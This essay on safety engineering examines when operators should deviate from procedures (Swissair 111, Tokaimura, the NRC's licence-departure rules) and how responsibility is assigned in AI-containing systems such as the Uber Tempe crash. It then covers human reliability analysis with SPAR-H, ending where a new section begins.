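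Dekker took this account from a newspaper article published less than five months after the crash. The official findings are more favourable to the captain. The aircraft had no fire detectors in the hidden area where the fire was burning, and the rules did not require any. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Swissair 111 Investigation Report* describes the crew's preparations as consistent with not knowing that the aircraft was on fire. Investigators also calculated that the crew could not have landed safely at Halifax even if they had started descending when they made their first urgency call.

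Swissair 111 is therefore poor evidence that following a checklist kills people, since a quicker decision at that point would not have saved the flight. It does show the uncertainty a crew can face when making that choice. The pilots did not know how badly damaged the aircraft was, how much time they had, or whether they could land without dumping fuel.

According to a finding reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the checklist would take 20 to 30 minutes to complete, long enough for an overheating component to start a fire. Regulations did not require a faster one. A methodical search for the source of smoke makes sense if a fan is failing, but it can use up all the time available if there is a fire.

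### Tokaimura: changing the process

The accident at the Tokaimura fuel plant in Japan on 30 September 1999 shows how an adaptation can fail. Workers were preparing a uranium solution. Enough uranium in a compact shape can become critical, meaning it sustains a nuclear chain reaction and emits intense radiation. The World Nuclear Association's *Tokaimura Criticality Accident 1999* explains that the approved process relied on limits on mass and volume, and on a storage column with a safe shape. A narrow column lets more neutrons escape through its sides than a wide tank does, so fewer remain to cause further fissions.

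CEA, the French atomic energy commission, describes three changes that the company made without consulting the safety authority. In 1993 workers began dissolving purified uranium in buckets, 2.4 kg at a time, instead of in the dissolving vessel. In 1996 the company extended this to impure uranium. Its own safety group approved both changes and its quality assurance manual listed them. In 1999 workers replaced the narrow columns with a wider precipitation tank, which had a mechanical stirrer and made it easier to mix different batches.

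The batch contained 16 kg of uranium, against a procedural maximum of 2.4 kg, according to Modern Power Systems' *Disaster in Tokai Mura*. The solution went critical as workers poured in the last bucketful. The chain reaction continued for nearly 20 hours, and two workers died. *Criticality Accident At Fuel Fabrication Plant*, from a US Department of Energy handbook, treats using the tank as a much more serious deviation than using the buckets, and reports that staff at all levels poorly understood what makes uranium go critical.

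Raz's argument is most persuasive here. The tank was quicker and mixed the solution better, so everything the workers could see counted in its favour. They did not understand the danger, so they could not weigh it against these benefits. Strict compliance would have protected them anyway, and training that explained the column's shape might have done so too.

The company's earlier changes make it hard to draw a simple lesson about obedience. A worker who dissolved uranium in a bucket in 1998 was following the manual but breaking the terms of the company's licence. James Reason notes in *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-based Behaviour* that some of the violations at Chernobyl were also part of the test plan, including disconnecting the emergency core cooling system. In *Human Factor Analysis of JCO Criticality Accident*, Furuta, Sasou and Kubota (2000) therefore looked for causes in the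 company's management and the government's regulation as well as in the workers' actions.

### Whether deviations cause accidents

Dekker cites a study done for an aircraft manufacturer that identified pilots' deviation from basic procedure as a primary factor in almost 100 accidents. He objects that a study of accidents alone cannot show whether deviation is more common before accidents than before safe landings.

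Airlines have since collected comparison data. In a line operations safety audit, a trained observer sits in the cockpit on a routine flight and records errors anonymously, with no penalty for the crew. *Intentionally Noncompliant* (Werfelman, 2013) reports results from more than 20,000 such flights at over 70 airlines. Observers recorded at least one case of intentional non-compliance on 49 per cent of these flights.

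Because the base rate is so high, finding a deviation before an accident means little by itself. If investigators found intentional non-compliance in 60 per cent of accidents, non-compliant flights would be only about 1.6 times as likely to crash as compliant ones. At 90 per cent, they would be about nine times as likely.

The audits also contain evidence against Dekker. Flights with no intentional non-compliance averaged 2.1 unintentional errors, those with one case averaged 3.9, and those with two or more averaged 7.5. Each group faced about the same number of outside threats, such as bad weather, so non-compliant crews were making more mistakes in similar conditions.

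Part of this relationship may come from how observers classify errors. They cannot ask a pilot whether a missed callout was deliberate, so when a crew misses the same one four or five times, they record it as intentional. A merely careless crew could therefore end up in the non-compliant group. Even if the classification were perfect, crews who skip checklists may simply be worse at other things.

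The audits record errors and near-misses, since accidents are too rare to appear in them. About 4 per cent of flights had an unstable approach, such as one that was too fast or too steep close to the ground. In 87 per cent of those cases the crew continued and landed uneventfully, in 10 per cent they landed long, short or well off the centreline, and in only 3 per cent did they abandon the approach. A crew that continues and lands normally learns that continuing works. Dekker describes how such successes become a new norm, so the next deviation looks small.

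*What Intentional Non-Compliance Tells Us About System Safety* (Cord and Powell, 2024) reports intentional non-compliance on 40 per cent of 700 US Air Force flights. On 10 per cent of flights, the crew failed to notice or correct at least one such error, though this rarely reduced safety margins. The Air Force used the findings to simplify checklists and change procedures, much as Dekker had recommended.

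Managers who rely on incident reports see few of the deviations from procedure. Mendoza, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The realities of procedure deviance*, interviewed 26 people who used procedures at a chemical company and 13 who administered them. On average, the users estimated that they deviated 31 per cent of the time, while the administrators estimated 20 per cent. Three administrators who based their estimates on internal error reports averaged 5 per cent. Individual answers ranged from never to 90 per cent, and all were self-reports from one company, so the gap between the groups is more informative than the exact figures.

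Nearly half of the users said they deviated more on tasks they did often, because they knew a better way. One inspected the underside of a rail car and dealt with everything there before climbing up, instead of switching between levels as the procedure required. Five said they deviated less when a task was hazardous. These users are applying something like the comparison above, though people can also overlook a danger in a familiar task, as happened at Tokaimura.

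Mendoza and colleagues also cite an international survey in which workers who deviated more from procedures had more incidents and near-misses. *Worker safety goes beyond human error*, by Callie Rainosek, reports that in the same research the quality of the procedures predicted deviations and incidents better than any characteristic of the workers. A bad procedure could cause both, by forcing people to improvise and by giving them wrong information. Enforcing it would then reduce deviations without making anyone safer.

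The evidence supports treating frequent deviation as a warning sign, but it does not show how many accidents stricter enforcement would prevent. Finding that out would require comparing similar workplaces with different policies.

### The case for strict compliance

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) considers compliance with approved procedures essential to safety and describes failure to follow them as one of the most pervasive human-factors problems in aircraft maintenance. This position does not require that deviations cause most accidents.

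Engineers analyse a plant assuming that people will operate it in certain ways. When an operator does something else, the evidence in the safety case may no longer apply, even if the operator's idea is good. Colleagues also plan around the procedure. A fitter who expects a valve to stay shut can die if someone opens it, even for a sensible reason. An organisation that allows exceptions for good reasons has to distinguish them from exceptions made for bad ones, usually after the event and from the accounts of the people involved.

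These arguments are strong in routine work, where there is time to ask permission or get a bad procedure changed. They weaken once an accident has taken the plant outside the conditions that engineers analysed, because following procedures no longer keeps the plant within those conditions. Dekker cites the Mann Gulch fire of 1949 in the United States, where the firefighters who died were those who obeyed the standing instruction to carry their tools everywhere.

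### A law that permits departure

Nuclear regulators have tried to keep strict compliance as the norm while allowing exceptions in emergencies. A US plant's licence includes technical specifications, which set operating limits and prescribe what to do when equipment fails or a limit is passed. In 1982 the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, acknowledged that its rules never allowed deviation from these specifications, and warned that absolute compliance in an emergency could be "a barrier to effective protective action".

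The NRC's example came from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The reactor had accumulators, tanks that use pressurised nitrogen to push water into the reactor when its pressure falls. Operators needed to isolate them to keep nitrogen out of the core, but the reactor was still at substantial pressure and the technical specifications prohibited isolating them in that state. Nobody had foreseen the situation during licensing. The NRC also pointed out that a routine equipment test might fall due during an emergency, and that doing it on time could distract the crew or put needed equipment out of use.

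The resulting rule, section 50.54(x) of Title 10 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, dates from 1983. It allows a licensee, the company that holds the licence, to take "reasonable action" that departs from a licence condition or technical specification if several requirements are met.

A crew may depart from the licence only in an emergency, when the action is immediately necessary to protect public health and safety. The NRC did not intend this power for cases where there was time to amend the licence. The power also applies only when no action within the licence that would give adequate or equivalent protection is "immediately apparent". The crew therefore has to prove only that no such action was apparent at the time, not that none existed. But if an adequate action within the licence is obvious, they must take it, even if they think one outside the licence would work better.

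In Raz's terms, the rule permits acting on some otherwise excluded reasons but not others. Public safety can justify a departure, but the cost of a shutdown cannot. Under a separate paragraph, 50.54(dd), national security objectives can also justify a departure in a national security emergency.

It was less clear whether "public" safety included the plant's own employees, and the Utility Workers Union of America (1982) raised the question. Its members worked at a reactor where high pressure in the containment building would trigger a spray of boric acid, with sodium hydroxide added after two minutes. A technical specification that kept the spray available could protect the neighbours while endangering anyone inside.

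Under 50.54(y), a licensed senior operator, or someone of higher rank, must approve the action before anyone takes it. NRC commissioner Victor Gilinsky had argued that senior operators should decide because ordinary reactor operators were not trained or tested on the reasons behind the technical specifications. That is a sensible safeguard against another Tokaimura. But the NRC later weakened the rationale for it in a draft clarification. *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008) explained that the decision passes to more senior company staff if they are available, and that they need neither hold an operator's licence nor consult someone who does.

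The NRC decided not to require approval from its own staff. Approval would have amounted to amending the licence, and it would have shifted the burden of safety from the company to the regulator, whose people on site might not be qualified to judge. Instead, the company has to report the departure. The 1982 proposal required the company to telephone beforehand if time permitted, and otherwise as soon as possible. Section 50.72 now sets a limit of one hour.

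### Judging a departure afterwards

The NRC expected to review every use of the power and accepted that it might sometimes disagree with what a company had done, but it would take enforcement action only if the departure had been unreasonable given all the relevant circumstances of the emergency.

A reasonable decision can still be wrong. The seven crews that left injection off reasoned in much the same way, but two of them were wrong. A reviewer who looks only at the outcome would criticise those two. A reviewer judging reasonableness would look at what each crew had checked, and might excuse all seven or criticise one of the five that happened to be right.

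The proposal gave no detailed standard for reasonableness and little guidance on when departures were allowable, and the NRC asked for comments on both. Among the companies that replied, Consumers Power, which ran nuclear plants in Michigan, wanted an agreed industry standard. It feared that operators who could not predict how their decisions would be reviewed would delay a departure until much further into an accident. Combustion Engineering, a reactor manufacturer, also worried about hesitation but thought that a detailed standard could restrict operators in the rare situations that mattered most. It asked the NRC to give great weight to how the operator had perceived events at the time.

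Both concerns are plausible, and they correspond to the two sides of Dekker's bind. 50.54(x) does not define "reasonable", but its reference to what was "immediately apparent" at least directs reviewers to the crew's position during the emergency rather than to what investigators worked out months later. Even a generous review helps only operators who know they may depart from the instructions, and the crews who overlooked the caution about injection did not know this.

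### Newer reactors, aircraft and ships

In March 2026 the NRC published Part 53, an optional set of licensing rules for commercial nuclear plants of any technology. Section 53.740(h), in the eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, repeats the conditions of 50.54(x) almost word for word, but the rules on who may approve a departure have changed. A senior operator must still approve it at plants that depend on operators to limit an accident, while a "generally licensed reactor operator" may do so at plants designed to limit one without operators.

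At the second type of plant, the same person may therefore both propose and approve a departure. This was already possible under the older rule when a senior operator proposed the departure. Both rules require a qualified person to approve it, but they do not guarantee a second opinion.

US pilots have a broader power. Under 14 CFR 91.3, the pilot in command is the final authority on the operation of the aircraft. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from any of the general operating rules as far as needed to deal with it. The pilot does not need approval and has to send a written report only if the FAA asks for one. The difference is understandable, since a pilot may have only seconds to act and nobody more senior on board.

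Rule 2 of the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea requires mariners to take account of special circumstances that may make a departure from the regulations necessary to avoid immediate danger. It also provides that nothing in the regulations excuses neglect of a precaution that good seamanship or the circumstances required. A captain who follows the steering rules and has a collision may therefore be at fault for failing to depart from them.

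In its 1982 comments, Arkansas Power & Light asked the NRC to make clear that using the new power to depart from a licence was entirely optional, so that nobody could penalise a plant for keeping to its licence. That would protect operators who comply, but it would also give a nervous crew one more reason to comply when departing from the licence would be safer.

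## Acting under a role: duties, authority and answerability

Under US rules, senior staff usually decide whether to depart from a reactor's licence, even if an ordinary operator sees the need first. Two people may read the same gauges equally well and still have different powers and duties because they hold different posts.

If an operator acts late, people ask what the operator's duties were, whether anyone could have performed them, and how the operator explains the delay. People use the word "responsible" in all of these questions, but with different meanings.

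### Four senses of "responsible"

H. L. A. Hart distinguished several senses of "responsible". *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, University of York) applies four of these senses to safety engineering. Suppose a control-room operator cuts off the feed too late and a vessel bursts.

Role responsibility is the set of obligations that come with a position. The operator had a duty to watch the pressure whether or not anything went wrong. Such duties may be specific, like keeping a log, or general, like taking care not to endanger colleagues.

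Causal responsibility means having contributed to the outcome. People, objects and events can all be causally responsible. The operator's delay contributed, but a corroded weld may have too.

Legal liability means having to pay compensation, obey a court order or face punishment. It does not always depend on causation or fault. An employer may be liable for what an employee did, and under strict liability a company may have to pay even if it took every reasonable precaution.

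Moral responsibility is harder to define. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the York work, treated it as a question of whether someone deserves blame or praise. The later version replaces this with answerability. People are answerable for something if others can properly ask them to justify it, and whether they deserve blame depends on the justification they give. For example, the operator who acted late might justify the delay by saying that fitters were standing beside the vent.

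Ryan and colleagues changed the definition partly because safety practitioners found talk of blame too condemnatory. Many safety organisations try to maintain a "just culture", in which people can report mistakes without fear, and a definition built on blame works against that. An accident can also happen in an acceptably safe system. Its engineers should be able to explain what they did, but blaming them would be unfair.

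In practice the two are harder to separate. Defining responsibility as answerability does not protect the person who has to answer, because a prosecutor can use an honest answer. The York team points out that lawyers may also use a safety case after an accident to establish who had which duty and who fell short. A clear record can expose a careless engineer as well as protect a careful one.

### Duties and authority in the St Andrews models

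The York method grew out of work at the University of St Andrews. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on responsibility and dependable systems, Dobson, Sommerville and Dewsbury treated a role as a collection of responsibilities. The holder owes each responsibility to an authority. A doctor, for example, owes duties to the patient, the practice, the health service and society, and these duties can conflict.

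Confusingly, they use "causal responsibility" for a duty to make something happen or prevent it, which York would call role responsibility, and "consequential responsibility" for having to answer for the result. A manager can delegate the duty but normally still has to answer for the result. Government ministers, for example, traditionally answer for mistakes in their departments that they knew nothing about. York's definition is narrower, because under it people are morally answerable only for results they contributed to causally.

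Dobson and colleagues describe a hospital where consultants had to order the drugs for each chemotherapy session. The consultants were busy and often forgot, so staff had to cancel sessions for very ill patients. To prevent this, a nurse checked the day before whether the drugs were on order. If not, the nurse placed an unsigned order, which the pharmacy knowingly accepted, and a signed prescription replaced it later.

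The nurse had taken on the duty of making sure the drugs arrived but had no authority to order them. A secure computer system that accepted orders only from consultants would have enforced the official allocation of authority. It would also have made the workaround harder without making the consultants any less forgetful.

*Responsibility Modelling for Resilience* (Baxter and Sommerville, 2011) shows how diagrams can reveal gaps in how duties are assigned. Each diagram links duties to the people or organisations that hold them and to the resources they need, such as information, time or equipment. When the St Andrews researchers diagrammed the flood evacuation plan for Carlisle in northern England, they found that it did not assign anyone to collect information about the evacuees. The police and the district council could each have assumed that the other would do it.

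A duty can also fail because two people both try to perform it, because nobody has told the holder about it, or because the holder lacks the ability or resources to perform it. The holder may have too many other duties, or may be absent with no deputy. Duties can conflict, as when the person who must deliver a project on time must also certify that its engineering is sound.

### How the York notation works

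Ryan and colleagues extended these diagrams from operational tasks to the development and regulation of systems that contain AI. Every statement in their notation has the form "actor is (type) responsible for occurrence". The actor may be a person, an institution or an AI-based system. The type is one of the senses of responsibility, and the occurrence is a decision, action or omission. An asterisk marks anything an AI system does.

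The diagrams also show resources, such as a warning, a training course or a set of data, and who uses them. This lets an analyst connect people who never meet. For example, someone who labels images for a training set may affect a driver years later through the software trained on them. Other links show who is subordinate to whom.

The analyst draws an initial model of the planned duties, what each actor produces and who relies on it. In a small example, an AI system watches for pedestrians and issues collision warnings, and a safety driver intervenes when warned.

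Next, the analyst applies guidewords to the duties and resources. Guidewords are short prompts, such as "late", "insufficient" or "missing", that safety engineers already use to identify ways equipment might fail. For example, if the warning is late, the driver may intervene too late to prevent a collision.

The analyst records the consequences in an analysed model by changing the type of responsibility wherever a person or system did not do what their role required. The AI system's duty to warn becomes causal responsibility for the late warning. The driver's duty to intervene becomes answerability for the late intervention, and possibly legal liability. If an actor did fulfil their role, the type of responsibility need not change. A missing warning would need a different analysed model, so one initial model can lead to several.

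It may be unjust that the driver in this small diagram has to answer for a delay that the machine partly caused. One purpose of the method is to identify such cases before an accident, and the team intends the models as evidence for a safety case. Two analysts could still draw the same accident differently, because the notation does not yet have criteria for deciding when a contribution makes someone answerable and when it is merely causal, and it does not measure how much each contribution mattered.

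### The collision in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019).

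The software first classified the pedestrian as a vehicle, then switched repeatedly between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". Each time it switched, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second after detecting an emergency, to prevent violent reactions to false alarms and give the driver time to take over. The software did not alert the driver when the delay began, and the car travelled almost 19 metres before it ended. By then the maximum permitted braking could not prevent the collision, and Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to soften an impact. The software sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before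 impact and began planning a gradual slowdown. The driver started to steer away 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph.

The driver's duties were to monitor the road and the automation, keep hands and foot hovering over the controls, take over in an emergency and log unusual events on a tablet. Video showed the driver looking down towards the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. Records from a streaming service showed that a television programme was playing on the driver's phone throughout the trip. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

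The table condenses the main entries in the York team's analysis.

| Actor | Duty beforehand | Shortfall | Responsibility afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated driving system | Warn of a collision | Late | Causal only |
| Safety driver | Watch for collisions and intervene | Insufficient monitoring, late intervention | Answerable, and criminally liable for endangerment |
| Uber's self-driving division | Analyse the risks of its tests | Insufficient | Answerable as an institution |
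| Uber's self-driving division | Check that drivers were attentive | Insufficient | Answerable as an institution |
| Pedestrian | Follow the rules of the road and watch for traffic | Crossed away from a crosswalk | Causal (answerable if she had survived) |

### How the risk reached the driver

The driver was the last safeguard partly because Uber had removed others. The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving, because Volvo's radar and Uber's used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that the sensors worked ideally and the driver did nothing. The Volvo's automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

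Until autumn 2017, Uber put a second employee in each car to log events. It then gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. A new tablet made logging simpler, but the driver had more to do and no colleague to notice a lapse.

Uber recorded its drivers on camera but seldom used the recordings to check on them, and usually only after someone had reported a possible infraction. Even with so few checks, it found 18 drivers who had broken the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained nine. Uber therefore had evidence that some drivers were not watching the road, but investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings.

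Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no manager working solely on safety. Arizona had no safety-focused approval process for testing self-driving cars, and federal safety self-assessments were voluntary, so Uber could rely on a single driver in each car without having to justify the decision to a regulator.

Ryan Conmy and colleagues describe this as one role transferring risk to another. They classified 11 of the NTSB's findings as definite causal contributions. Six concerned Uber, three regulators or lawmakers, one the pedestrian and one the driver. These counts do not measure blame, since one failure can matter more than six others.

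### Who answered for it in court

Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and the company settled with Herzberg's family out of court without admitting liability. Ryan and colleagues regard the settlement as a missed chance to test who is liable when such a system causes harm.

Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. In July 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge imposed three years' supervised probation. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), the prosecutor told the court that the driver had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. But Uber's procedures also required the driver to log events. The defence argued that Uber had made a collision inevitable by sending drivers out alone. It also disputed the main accusation, saying the driver had been looking at work messages on a second phone while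 the programme played on the passenger seat.

The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. The agency does not assign fault, and US law bars its reports from civil actions for damages. Even so, a reader could easily take "probable cause" as identifying the person most to blame.

### A clinical example worked out in advance

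Ryan and colleagues also applied their method to a program, still in development, that predicts whether a patient with type 2 diabetes has a high or low risk of a complication, such as a heart attack, within six months. A clinician uses the prediction as a second opinion and may disregard it.

The developers trained the program on records from many clinics, with about 20 records from less deprived patients for every one from more deprived patients. About 15 per cent of the data was missing for the more deprived group, compared with about 5 per cent for the others. The program may therefore make more mistakes about the more deprived group.

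The researchers found that nobody in the initial model had a duty to collect data for training AI. Clinic staff kept the records to treat patients, and one missing test result makes almost no difference to the whole dataset, so it would make little sense to trace a wrong prediction back to one nurse.

The researchers therefore added a duty to compensate for the bias and gave it to the AI developer, who has the skills to estimate missing values statistically. If the training is still insufficient, the developer is answerable for that, but may have a good answer if they reduced the bias as far as possible and disclosed what remains.

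The clinician would still have to answer for a wrong treatment decision. Ryan and colleagues argue that the model helps because it gives the clinician reason to be more sceptical of predictions about deprived patients. But a clinician who has been warned and still follows a wrong prediction is harder to excuse, so disclosure can pass some of the developer's risk to the clinician. The example is hypothetical, and the method still needs a trial on a real safety case.

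### When nobody answers, or the wrong person does

A responsibility gap exists when an AI system contributes to harm and it is difficult to hold anyone responsible. Engineers cannot fully predict how learned software will behave or list every situation it will meet, so even careful work may not prevent a failure. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which examines rescue teams that work with drone swarms, gives the example of drones missing a casualty when no designer, operator or commander can be held to account. The changing classifications at Tempe may have left such a gap, unless someone could show that careless engineering had caused them.

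In the problem of many hands, by contrast, there may be people who should answer for a failure, but the organisation makes them hard to identify. In the York model, the poor risk assessment could be attributed only to "Uber", because the accident report named no individuals. Staff had worked under pressure to deliver, and some had felt discouraged from raising safety concerns. Better records of who decided what would help identify who should answer, but would do little to address a failure that nobody could have foreseen.

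An operator can end up with too much of the blame. Lawton and colleagues (2024) warned that clinicians could become "liability sinks" for AI, absorbing blame for outputs they did not create and may not be able to check. Clinicians may have to answer for the result whether they follow the system's advice or ignore it.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already described something similar as a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the larger system. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) quotes her argument about Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The main causes lay in the interaction between the pilots and the automation, which no certification covered. The autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way its certification recognised, so only the pilots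 could be counted as having failed.

*Unsafe at any AUC* is only partly right to treat Tempe as another moral crumple zone. The driver had a clear view of the road and was breaking a rule against using a phone. It was reasonable to demand an explanation from the driver and, on the NTSB's evidence, to find it inadequate. The stronger complaint is that no court asked Uber's managers to explain why they had switched off the Volvo's automatic braking and removed the second employee.

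Operators may also find it hard to see responsibility as shared. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), participants oversaw a system while an AI narrowed their possible interventions to six, four, two or one. The number of options did not affect how responsible they judged the AI and its developer to be.

### What makes a duty fair

Baxter and Sommerville's findings on how duties fail suggest that it is fair to hold people to a duty only if they have information about what is happening, enough time to act, and the competence and authority to do the job.

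The Tempe driver had most of these. Nothing blocked the driver's view of Herzberg, and two to four seconds would probably have been enough time. Uber's training lasted at least three weeks and used moving dummies to simulate pedestrians. The driver had completed the route 73 times with the software in control, and could take over at any moment by steering or braking.

The assessment is different if the driver's duty was to respond to a warning. The software gave no sign that it was holding back the brakes, and nobody can stop a car in the 0.2 seconds left after its alert. It is fair to ask the driver to explain the failure to watch the road, but not the failure to respond to the alert. A single duty to "supervise the vehicle" would hide this difference.

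Competence is the most doubtful condition, because training may not be enough to keep a person watching a machine that usually works. The NTSB called the driver's prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor an automated system less carefully than it needs. If most people would eventually stop watching, the duty is beyond the abilities of whoever holds it. Uber would then be answerable for depending on that duty, though the driver would still not be excused for streaming a television programme.

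In other systems, the information may be missing altogether. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* describes an operator who is blamed for approving a casualty's triage category (a ranking of urgency) without any means of checking it. The paper recommends logging what the operator could see at the time as well as what they decided, so that a reviewer could tell whether the operator was careless or lacked the information needed to make the decision properly.

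These conditions also apply to engineers. If an engineer has a duty to report hazards but managers discourage bad news, the engineer has the information and the competence but lacks the authority to get the report acted on.

### Whether a machine could answer

In the York notation, an AI system can have a task before an accident, but afterwards it can have only causal responsibility, on the grounds that it has no agency. Ryan Conmy and colleagues make a similar point using another of Hart's senses of responsibility, capacity responsibility, which is the mental capacity a person needs before anyone can hold them liable or morally responsible. They follow current orthodoxy in assuming that autonomous systems lack this capacity, but leave open whether one could ever have it.

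The notation treats Uber as morally answerable, which casts doubt on this assumption because a company has no mind of its own either. But people inside a company can give its reasons, change how it works and compensate those it has harmed. The driving software at Tempe could do none of these things, so it was not answerable if answerability depends on them. A language model can produce a fluent justification, but this may not describe what produced the output, and the developer decides whether anything changes as a result. York's conclusion therefore holds for these systems without a theory of machine minds.

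Yazdanpanah and colleagues (2022) argue for programming AI systems to be responsible. Ryan and colleagues object that nobody knows how to do this in practice. Engineers can build useful parts of it, such as software that records its decisions and alerts the operator when it cannot perform a task. An alert at the start of the one-second hold might have helped at Tempe, though it would have come very late. But a machine with these features is only performing its task better, and someone still has to justify its design. Dobson and colleagues warned that people who blame "the computer" are often refusing to look at those who specified, designed or bought the system, or supplied its data.

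Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023) argue that a responsibility gap can be welcome, because it spares individuals unfair blame and because handing a decision to AI can relieve people of a heavy burden. A clinician who has to choose which patient to treat first could feel that relief. But it depends on people accepting that nobody is to blame, and at Tempe the driver was blamed despite the uncertainty about the software. A gap is more likely to spare everyone if the system has no operator to take the blame.

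Even then, somebody should have to explain why the software discarded a pedestrian's history each time it reclassified her. Ryan and colleagues reject the idea of welcome gaps partly because engineers need such explanations to prevent the next accident. After the collision, Uber reviewed its own work, discussed safety problems with the NTSB, and then changed the software to keep each object's history and to stop holding back the brakes. The NTSB obtained its explanations without assigning fault to anyone.

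## Estimating how often an operator will fail

Engineers who write a safety case need to know in advance how likely an operator is to make an error, such as acting too late. Human reliability analysis is the part of safety engineering that estimates this likelihood, expressed as a human error probability. *Hazard Analysis of Interactive Systems* (Hussey and Atchison, 2000) defines this probability as the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for error.

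An analyst can count the errors in a task that people repeat often. If operators misread a gauge 3 times in 1,000 readings, the probability of a misreading is 0.003. But most of the actions that matter in a safety case are rare, and some have never happened at the plant. For these actions, analysts have to estimate the probability from the steps of the task, general error rates and their own judgement of the working conditions.

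### From a task to a number in a risk model

Suppose an operator must cut off the feed to a reaction vessel when an alarm sounds. The analyst breaks this into steps: notice the alarm, work out that the pressure really is rising, decide to cut the feed, and close the correct valve. For each step, the analyst goes through a list of typical errors, such as acting too late, leaving the step out, or doing the right thing to the wrong object, for example closing a neighbouring valve.

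The analyst then works out which errors could lead to a hazard and looks for ways to prevent them. For example, an interlock could stop anyone from closing the neighbouring valve while the feed is running. Hussey and Atchison put this stage before estimating probability, so the estimate covers only the risk that remains.

Analysts then put the number into a model of the whole system. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a loss of cooling, and branches according to whether each safeguard works. A fault tree starts with an unwanted outcome and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In either diagram, "operator fails to cut the feed" appears beside the failures of pumps and valves.

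*Recovery Actions in PRA for the Risk Methods Integration and Evaluation Program* (Weston, Whitehead and Graves, 1987) describes the arithmetic for nuclear plants. If a combination of equipment failures would damage the core once in 10,000 years without help from the operators, and the operators fail to help 1 time in 10, the combination causes damage once in 100,000 years. Because the analyst multiplies the two figures, a human error probability that is ten times too low makes the estimate of this part of the risk ten times too low.

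Weston and colleagues also tested whether expert judgement could supply the numbers. Instructors and operators rated how hard various faults were to recognise and evaluate, and the researchers compared the ratings with the times crews took on the simulator for the LaSalle nuclear plant. The ratings were inconsistent and had little or no relation to the times, so the researchers abandoned them, grouped similar actions and fitted ten curves to the simulator times. Each curve gives the probability that a crew has still not diagnosed the problem after a given number of minutes.

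### How SPAR-H works

SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis) is a quick method that NRC analysts use. It starts from a nominal error probability of 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. "Diagnosis" covers all the thinking, including a simple decision to act. The action figure comes from error rates for actions such as pressing a button or turning a dial. Few important tasks are that simple, so Whaley, Kelly and colleagues tell analysts in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (2011) to include both parts unless they can justify leaving one out.

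The analyst then rates eight performance shaping factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the design of displays and controls, fitness for duty, and work processes. Each rating has a multiplier, which is 1 for normal conditions. Whaley and colleagues advise analysts to keep a factor at 1 unless they have enough information to judge it and it clearly affects performance. They also warn against counting one problem twice. If a task takes a long time only because it is complex, the analyst should not penalise it for both complexity and lack of time.

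Let N be the nominal probability and S the product of the eight multipliers. The basic estimate of the failure probability is N × S. For a crew dealing with a highly complex fault (multiplier 5) under high stress (2) with a poor procedure (5), S is 50 and the estimate for diagnosis is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5.

With a few more bad conditions, this product would exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability. SPAR-H therefore has an adjusted formula:

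HEP = (N × S) / (N × (S − 1) + 1).

For the same crew, this gives 0.5/1.49, or about 0.34. The adjustment multiplies the odds of failure instead of the probability. A probability of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying those odds by 50 gives 50 to 99, a probability of 50/149. The result stays below 1 however large S becomes.

The guidance differs on when to use the adjustment. The original worksheets of 2005 apply it whenever three or more factors are worse than normal, so this crew's estimate is 0.34. Whaley and colleagues reserve it for products above 1, so the estimate remains 0.5. Under their rule, worse conditions can produce a lower estimate. For example, a combined multiplier of 80 gives 0.8, but a multiplier of 125 gives 1.25, which the analyst then adjusts to 0.56. The estimate can drop in a similar way under the 2005 rule when a third factor becomes worse than normal. Applying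 the adjustment every time would prevent both drops.

The choice between 0.34 and 0.5 does not matter much, because the multipliers are rough. SPAR-H's main documents did not explain where they came from, and Boring and Blackman (2007), who helped to develop the method, later wrote a paper to trace the multipliers' origins. Both estimates are too high for anyone to rely on this crew, and the ratings show which conditions to improve. A good procedure alone would reduce S to 10 and the estimate to about 0.1.

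Very low estimates deserve more suspicion. Whaley and colleagues point out that men in their forties die of heart attacks at a rate of about one in a million per hour, so an analyst who claims an error probability of one in a million has ignored a cause of failure about as likely as all the others together. They suggest a lower limit of 1 in 100,000 for a single task. The limit is needed even when operators have extra time, because they may make a mistake they cannot undo. The crew at Three Mile Island had hours available and still made mistakes.

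### When one mistake makes another more likely

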